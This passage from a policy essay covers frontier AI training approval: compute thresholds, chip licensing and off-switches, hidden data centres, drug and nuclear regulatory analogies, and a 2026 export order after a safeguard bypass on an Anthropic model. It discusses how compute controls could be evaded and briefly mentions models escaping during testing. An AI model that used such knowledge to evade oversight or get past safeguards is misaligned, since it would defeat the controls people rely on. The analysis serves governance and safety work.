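Supporters of thresholds can reply that efficient models usually follow larger ones. If the authority had studied the first model to reach a new level, it would know what to expect from smaller models that match it. That is a good reason to watch the largest runs, but the authority would still have no power to block the smaller ones. A new level of capability also doesn't always begin with a run clearly above the threshold. Experts disagree, for example, about whether o1 would have come under SB 1047.

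### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of individual models. In their sample text, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. An authority could check accounts and budgets to see who is covered before training begins. The spending threshold would need revising less often than a threshold for models, because companies change more slowly than training methods. Regulating developers would also let the authority deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a new training method.

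According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if half of that went on serving customers, the company would have spent $1 billion on development in less than three weeks. In all of 2023 it spent only $433 million on computing, so a $1 billion trigger might have missed a leading developer then.

A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer for dangerous models from smaller developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek to show that a small company can build an influential model, and warn against using general measures of company size, such as the number of employees.

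The larger problem for an approval system is that a company trigger does not identify which runs need approval. A covered developer conducts a great many experiments, and requiring approval for each one would halt its research. The law would still need a rule about size or method to separate important runs from routine experiments. A company trigger also suits a national law better than a worldwide block, since a military laboratory may publish no accounts.

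### Triggers that measure the model

Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used to train it, but they come too late to decide who needs approval. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers by their "determination time", which is when someone can first measure them. Only two of the triggers below can be fully measured before training.

| Trigger | Available before training? | Main weakness for an approver |
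|---|---|---|
| Planned computation | Yes | Misses efficient methods and later improvements |
| Company spending | Yes | Does not identify a particular run |
| Capability tests | Only for earlier models | The new model may have new skills |
| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | Small experiments may understate the gain |
| Number of users | No | Ignores models that a company uses only internally |

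A common proposal is to use computation as the filter and capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that neither can replace the other. In an approval system, the tests would have to be run on the developer's previous model or on checkpoints from the training run.

As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, using test results to trigger regulation also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the rules. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem, but the law would have to give them access before anyone knew whether the company was covered.

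Effective compute is meant to account for better methods by multiplying the computation in a run by the improvement in efficiency. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a method that was three times as efficient in small experiments. The effective size is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now, because experts have not agreed how to calculate it and the figures could reveal trade secrets. Small experiments may also understate the gain. In the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the advantage rose from 6.3 in the smaller run to 26 in a run 30 times larger.

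### Revising the threshold

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, and society may become better at defending itself. Cheaper chips may bring so many small developers above the threshold that the regulator cannot supervise them all.

The threshold should rise with the largest runs if the authority is looking for unprecedented abilities, but it has to fall as methods improve if the aim is to keep a known ability out of reach, such as expert help with biological weapons. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, it would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in two years. The cheapest run that needed approval would then cost $140,000 instead of $14 million, even if chips did not become cheaper. Many universities could afford that, so the authority would face far more applications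 from people with few resources to prepare them.

A threshold would need frequent review. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether it needs to change. In two months, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.5 at Epoch AI's rate and 2 at MIRI's highest rate. With yearly reviews, it could fall by a factor of 10 to 60 between reviews. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but Ansari notes that the law contains no formula for doing so automatically.

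A formula would update the threshold faster than a committee. Heim and Koessler mention one that sets it at a tenth of the computing power used in the largest run so far. The threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, but if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run just below the threshold could match today's largest model within a year. Experts would still need the power to correct the formula.

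The AI Act also has a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a risky model below the threshold. A similar panel could help decide which training runs need approval, but only if it knew about them in advance, and developers have no duty to report runs that fall below every threshold. One solution is to set a lower threshold for notice than for approval. For example, developers might have to report any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and get permission for any run above 10²⁵. The panel could then order a full review of a reported run below 10²⁵ if it used an unfamiliar method. It would need a short deadline to order the review, because otherwise every reported run would have to wait as if it needed approval.

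## Whether a worldwide block could be enforced

A developer can ignore a threshold and train above it, so governments would have to control the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: preventing unapproved runs on known chips, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think present technology is good enough to control both known chips and new ones. Inspectors could keep every known chip in a monitored building. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, they could cut the power and check that it stayed off. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments could follow each new chip from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not law, cost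 or politics, and it excludes consumer graphics cards.

Cutting the power to a building also stops every approved project inside it. Chip licensing would be more selective. It would also be the most literal way to block training by default, because a chip would do no work until it was authorized.

### How a chip licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. It works in five steps:

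1. Each chip has an identity number that its owner cannot easily change. It also stores the regulator's public key, which lets it recognise the regulator's signature.
2. The owner sends the number to the regulator and asks for a licence.
3. If the regulator agrees, it sends back a small file that names the chip, sets an amount of use and has its own serial number. The regulator signs the file with a private key that nobody else holds.
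4. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number. If the licence is genuine and unused, the chip adds the permitted amount to an internal meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and if it finds none it refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 running continuously at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week. A 29-day run on 10,000 chips would need five licences per chip, or 50,000 in total. Software could sign these automatically. If the authority withdrew approval partway through, it could end the run within a week by not signing any more licences. The chips would not need an internet connection, since the owner could bring in the licences on a storage device.

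Such a licence permits a chip to be used for any computation. Petrie measured use in clock cycles because they are easy to count and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. An authority that had approved one training run would still need inspectors to check that the licensed chips were carrying out only that run.

The commercial technology for this already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which activates extra features in server processors that customers have already bought. They rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but weak against tampering.

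### Off-switches built into the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs to function. A circuit's allowance for that operation is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the circuit generates a random number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

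The off switch has to be engaged by default, so that a chip stops working unless it receives a new licence. An authority can always decline to send the next licence, but it cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip if it doesn't know where the chip is or if the owner keeps it disconnected.

The design also has drawbacks for honest users. A faulty circuit could disable an authorised chip, and the operator of a sealed data centre would have to let a little data out with each licence request.

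Controls built into chips would also take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in December 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, most of the chips companies owned would lack them.

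### What exists now

According to Ansari's April 2026 review, the measures a treaty would need most are the least developed. Most of the ratings below are Ansari's.

| Measure | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records of who used which chips and for how long | In use for billing |
| Inspecting data centres | Possible now |
| Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies | Possible soon, through software |
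| Repeating part of a declared training run to confirm it | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative; no prototype |

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a company could build a proof of concept for firmware licensing in three months and a sturdier version in six. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still described research on hardware licensing as "nascent". The main obstacle may be commercial. NVIDIA wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Governments would probably have to compel NVIDIA to adopt licensing, or persuade it by permitting sales that export controls now forbid.

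None of the measures available today would reliably stop a skilled and well-funded owner who tried to defeat them. Nobody has built the stronger designs, so how well they would resist such an owner is unknown.

How much it matters if some chips evade controls depends on what the controls are for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables a chip when its licence expires or it moves somewhere forbidden, but says this will not give "perfect security". The firmware is meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. An export control can succeed even if some chips are smuggled, because a rival with fewer chips makes slower progress. A worldwide block like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which is meant to prevent even one breakout, could fail if it lost track of enough chips for a single large training run.

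### What a chip can reveal about its work

An H100 chip already records its operations, data transfers and power use. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such readings, and Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The tests took place in computing centres whose users had no reason to disguise their work. If the software also mistook 5% of other jobs for AI training, a centre that ran 10,000 such jobs would have to investigate 500 false alarms.

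Two projects would take measurements from outside the chip, so that a government would not have to trust a rival's hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 drew during training, inference and unrelated work, to compare a company's declaration with what the chip was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing through a cluster's network for later checks. The design is schematic and does not specify which work a treaty should allow.

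Inspectors could also repeat part of a run. The developer would save the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. The inspectors would choose a few intervals, repeat the training on a cluster both sides trusted, and check whether they got the same weights. This could confirm that a declared run took place as the developer described it, but it would not reveal an undeclared run.

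All of these methods measure the size and type of the work. They could show that a developer had kept to an approved plan, but the authority would still have had to judge the plan's danger before approving it.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory for frontier chips would be very hard to build and even harder to hide.

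Chips are harder to track after they are sold. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, found that large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls. One remedy is to check each chip's approximate location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

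The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes NVIDIA, has publicly called the chip-tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the end of November, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to prove where their chips are.

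The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way of revealing that they had gone to a forbidden destination. In mid-November, Congress was considering it for the annual defence bill. The government could accept regular audits in place of location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these audits are only "periodic", whereas nuclear inspectors also arrive at short notice. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Location checks would therefore help governments find chips, but a worldwide block would need further laws to control the chips.

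### Finding hidden chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns AI chips does not tell a government where they are. Epoch AI has located sites holding about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. A government with access to sales records, building permits and informants could locate many more.

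Whether satellites can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. In one open study, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

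Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10 megawatts are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure depends on the only open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

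Whether that is good enough depends on the limit the authority is trying to enforce. The table gives how long a hidden site would need at 40% of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Aguirre's ban above 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable on these figures, because anyone breaking it would need an enormous site or many years. MIRI's ban above 10²⁴ FLOP does not look enforceable, at least by satellite, because someone could break it in a month at a site too small for satellites to identify. Higher limits would be easier to enforce but more likely to permit dangerous models, especially as training methods improve.

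### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

The MIRI draft responds to this problem with its limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. If 16 chips worked without interruption at 990 trillion FLOP/s each, they would perform

16 × (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Dividing each of the draft's limits by that speed gives

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years, and

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week.

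Real clusters run below full capacity, and at 40% utilization the training times would be about five years and 18 days. At either rate, a prohibited run on 16 chips would take long enough for inspectors or informants to have a fair chance of discovering it.

The lower limit is much harder to enforce. A run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, yet anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could finish one in a few weeks. Lowering the cluster limit would not solve this, because the limit would have to be less than a fifth of one chip to make a run of 10²² FLOP take two years. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft therefore depends on developers obeying the law, with some help from whistleblowers.

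The two-year margin would also shrink. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, after two years the same 16 chips could take about 80 days to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

### If a major state stays out

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million AI chips to China. If each matched an H100 and all of them worked together at 40% of full speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days. The chips belong to different owners and could not easily be used together, but a tenth of them could complete the run in about nine months. A block without China could therefore not enforce even the highest of the proposed limits. A block without the United States would be weaker still, since most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres.

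Smaller countries are less of a problem at first. Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* that the members of an agreement might manage a few holdouts through diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force. Members could also refuse to sell them chips and chip-making machines. Managing a holdout becomes harder if it has already bought a large stock of this hardware, or if researchers move there to continue work restricted elsewhere.

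Barnett expects any agreement to begin with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. That depends on most countries continuing to side with one or the other, and on the two avoiding a war.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a veto

Chip licences could enforce the mutual veto in the MIRI draft automatically. If every licence needed both governments' signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centres within a week or so by refusing to sign, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. If one signature were enough, each government could keep licensing its own companies over the other's objection.

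Under a compromise, each of the two largest powers would authorize the use of chips on its own territory while the other's inspectors watched. Either could then start a forbidden run, but its rival would probably notice and could resume its own training. The two powers would have a warning system instead of a physical block, while everyone else would still be blocked.

Neither government has publicly offered to accept a veto. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA's executives over suspected "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20 chip, which would be much less intrusive than a veto. Ansari considers remote disablement speculative because many states would refuse to let anyone else disable their computers. President Trump, who has refused to slow American AI development, seems no more likely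 to accept a foreign veto.

Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification now. He thinks they might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe. That is plausible, but the agreement would have to wait until they changed their minds, which might happen only after a serious accident.

### How nuclear safeguards compare

Supporters of a block often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared material, visit sites, operate cameras, take environmental samples and study satellite images. Ansari concludes from their work that AI hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

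Inspectors would have to find a hidden training run quickly. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A government that has diverted plutonium must still build a weapon, which gives other countries some time to react, whereas a developer that has finished training already has the model and can copy it. Stored chips are also harder to find because, unlike plutonium, they don't give off radiation or leave traces that inspectors can detect.

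An AI agreement would also differ politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and asked the others not to build any. An AI agreement would first have to restrain the countries that lead in AI.

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union could accept invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Both sides had thousands of warheads, however, so neither could have gained much by hiding ten more. One hidden training run could matter far more if it produced superintelligence. Inspections also continue only while both governments want them. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in 2023.

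Military sites would be especially hard to check under an AI agreement. A government might refuse to open a secret data centre even if it contained no forbidden work, and its rival would then have to decide whether to trust it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how countries would check each other, so their favourable view of the first two tasks assumes that each country enforces the rules honestly at home.

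### The 2026 appeals for international pacing

Developers made general appeals. Anthropic called for an option to pause, and according to Sanders' data centre bill, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expressed support for a slowdown under certain conditions. Researchers made more specific requests. Ansari called for investment in hardware that could verify compliance with a treaty, and Barnett asked the United States and China to start by exchanging the locations of their major AI data centres and information about their systems' abilities.

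A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do will never have to keep its promise while nobody can check whether the rivals have slowed down. Better verification would let the public test whether companies keep such promises. It would also help governments that wanted a milder agreement than a block, such as a shared emergency stop or a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

### The argument that the chance is closing

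*The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later decided that they must. The trends it describes include:

- the spread of chips to more owners and countries, through both smuggling and ordinary sales;
- better training methods, including ones that make it easier to train a model across separate sites;
- the automation of AI research, which would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective;
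- growing dependence on AI, which would make restraint unpopular, and growing political influence for the companies that sell it.

Barnett estimates that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, so controlling a dangerous model after training would mean monitoring small clusters everywhere. Deleting the model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains.

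Barnett distinguishes these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method or recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett recommends that governments act early by keeping a record of chips, requiring new ones to report their location, encouraging customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keeping chip-making in few countries.

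One difficulty with this argument is that it does not establish when the window will close. The same reasoning would have supported action five years ago and will support it five years from now, and it cannot show that the window is still open. It is still a good argument for more modest measures such as a chip register, which would be hard to create once millions of untracked chips are in private hands and which a government could abandon if it proved unnecessary. It is a weaker argument for imposing a block now, and Barnett does not present his recommendations as a halt.

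At the current speed of progress, small, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous before chips with built-in off-switches become common in the 2030s. A worldwide block that began in the next few years would therefore have to depend on inspectors, monitored buildings and the power supply, with firmware licences as an extra precaution.

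## What an approver's mistakes and power would cost

An authority that can stop every frontier training run will sometimes block runs it should have allowed. It may also approve a run that turns out to be dangerous, or use its power against a company its leaders dislike. No such authority has existed for AI training. The closest evidence comes from the regulators of drugs and nuclear reactors, and from June 2026, when the US government briefly made itself the approver of two AI models.

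### What slow and hasty drug approvals cost

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting target dates for reviews. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life because the faster reviews got drugs to them sooner. Patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, patients in the 1980s lost more years of life to the agency's slower reviews than its extra caution could have saved.

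Review deadlines can also lead to mistakes. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data.

A single wrong approval can do great harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

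The harm from a late approval is harder to count. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could prevent about 10,000 American deaths a year. Doctors then discovered that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Some Americans had probably died because the FDA kept the drug out, while others had avoided a serious injury.

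Officials usually get more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something good. The victims of a bad drug know that it harmed them, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know it exists. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve the sedative thalidomide before it was known to cause severe birth defects. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, could not find a single congressional investigation into the agency's failure to approve a drug, though hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

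This imbalance could change which training runs are approved. If a dangerous run would do 20 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the approval rule from the discussion of forecasts allows at most a 4.8% chance of danger. An official who weighs a visible disaster ten times as heavily would treat the harm as 200 times the benefit, and would refuse any run with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. That official would refuse a run with a 1% chance, although approving it would be the better decision.

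A regulator can be too strict with some products and too lenient with others. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares the usual statistical standard, which lets through about 2.5% of ineffective drugs, with the standard that would do patients the most good. It estimates that the better standard would let through 24–28% of ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. An AI authority that applied one standard of proof to both a weather model and a general-purpose agent would probably make the same kind of error.

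It is less clear that an AI regulator would be too cautious overall. The FDA sped up its work on AIDS drugs after patients protested outside its headquarters in 1988, and AI companies have far more money than those patients had and far more users than there were patients. A president who wants to beat China would add to the pressure to approve. Because nobody would be left to blame the regulator after human extinction, fear of blame is also a poor guide to that risk, which is the worst one.

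### Why an "FDA for AI" is harder to run

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They doubt that this system would suit frontier AI if governments simply copied it.

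An approver would have trouble defining the product. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can change a model every week, and customers can give the model new tools or train it further. Several companies may share the work, so it can be unclear who should apply. A dangerous model could also harm people who never used it, whereas a drug mainly harms the people who take it. Regulators can't reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms they fear.

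A drug reviewer also has an agreed test. In a typical trial, doctors give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an older treatment to others, then compare an outcome such as survival. AI evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model is safe. Even on a narrower question, METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart to reconcile.

Approval of AI training would also lack a trial stage. Drug companies usually test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, so a bad drug can fail before most people are exposed to it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although all of them looked promising in the laboratory. Laboratory evidence can screen out obvious hazards, but it is poor at predicting which drugs will succeed. A training licence would have to be based on similarly early evidence.

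Even a small first trial can cause serious harm. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, within minutes of one another. The dose was a tiny fraction of what had seemed safe in monkeys, but all six men suffered organ failure. Regulators afterwards told researchers to start with one volunteer and wait before dosing others. An AI authority could similarly approve training in small steps, but a model that escapes during a test can reach people outside it, unlike a drug reaction, which affects only the volunteer. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, the stage of AI development most like a clinical trial.

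Carpenter and Ezell think governments could still consider approval later, after learning from lighter kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That order is sensible for ordinary risks, but supporters of a worldwide block would answer that drug regulators learned their job only after several disasters.

### Nuclear licensing and the cost of delay

At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify a small reactor. It had spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing the application. The certification took effect in early 2023. By then, NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version that needed another approval. Its first planned American project collapsed the same year because costs had risen.

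Six years is a long time for a reactor design, and it would be absurd for an AI model, because the leading language model six years before December 2026 was GPT-3.

Licensing explains only part of the delay in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Construction then took more than a decade, and the total cost passed $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. Some of the commission's caution may also have been worth the delay and expense, since no accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a confirmed radiation death among the public.

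Refusing a reactor often means burning more coal or gas. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. A regulator that considers only reactor accidents ignores such deaths. In 2024 Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The law creating an AI authority could require it from the start to weigh the benefits lost when it refuses approval.

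In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and MIRI treaty co-author Aaron Scher treat the drug, nuclear and aviation regulators as models for AI. They expect an AI scheme to have "the flexibility and agility that previous approval regimes lack", but they give little reason to expect this and warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

### Large companies and dependent regulators

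If an application for a training licence cost $10 million to prepare, it would add about 7% to the cost of renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 71% for a run of 10²⁵. A company that trains many models could also spread the cost of lawyers and testing staff over all of them.

Drug regulation had a similar effect. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the FDA's rules sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. Larger companies lost a little productivity but gained more in sales because they had fewer competitors.

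Supporters of licensing reply that only a few companies can afford frontier training anyway, but that argument weakens if the authority lowers the threshold as training methods improve. Fee waivers would help smaller applicants a little. The FDA, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a major drug application but waives the fee for a small company's first one. But the fee is a small part of the expense, so a government that wanted more competition would also have to help with the testing.

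A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI authority would also be tempted to delegate, because developers have most of the expertise and nearly all of the computing power. The US government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has only about 30 staff.

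### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations that defend computer networks, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and several other groups had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

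Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary and that a 24-hour scramble followed. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

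At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

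#### What the two sides said

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account, saying that the bypass could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that Fable had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the same task to other models. All of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

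The government did not publish its technical evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate. But Anthropic described a test that others could repeat, and says CAISI's researchers came to regard the safeguards as extraordinarily strong.

Many people suspected that the Commerce order in June was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge struck down the March designation as unconstitutional, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". An appeals court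 upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, so that dispute remains unsettled. Neither ruling concerned the Commerce order, and nobody has proved that it was retaliation.

#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad.

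The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technology.

Using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export, because the user only sends a question and gets an answer, and the weights stay on the company's computers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers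 of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

#### How it ended

On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order after his department evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but kept the right to reimpose it.

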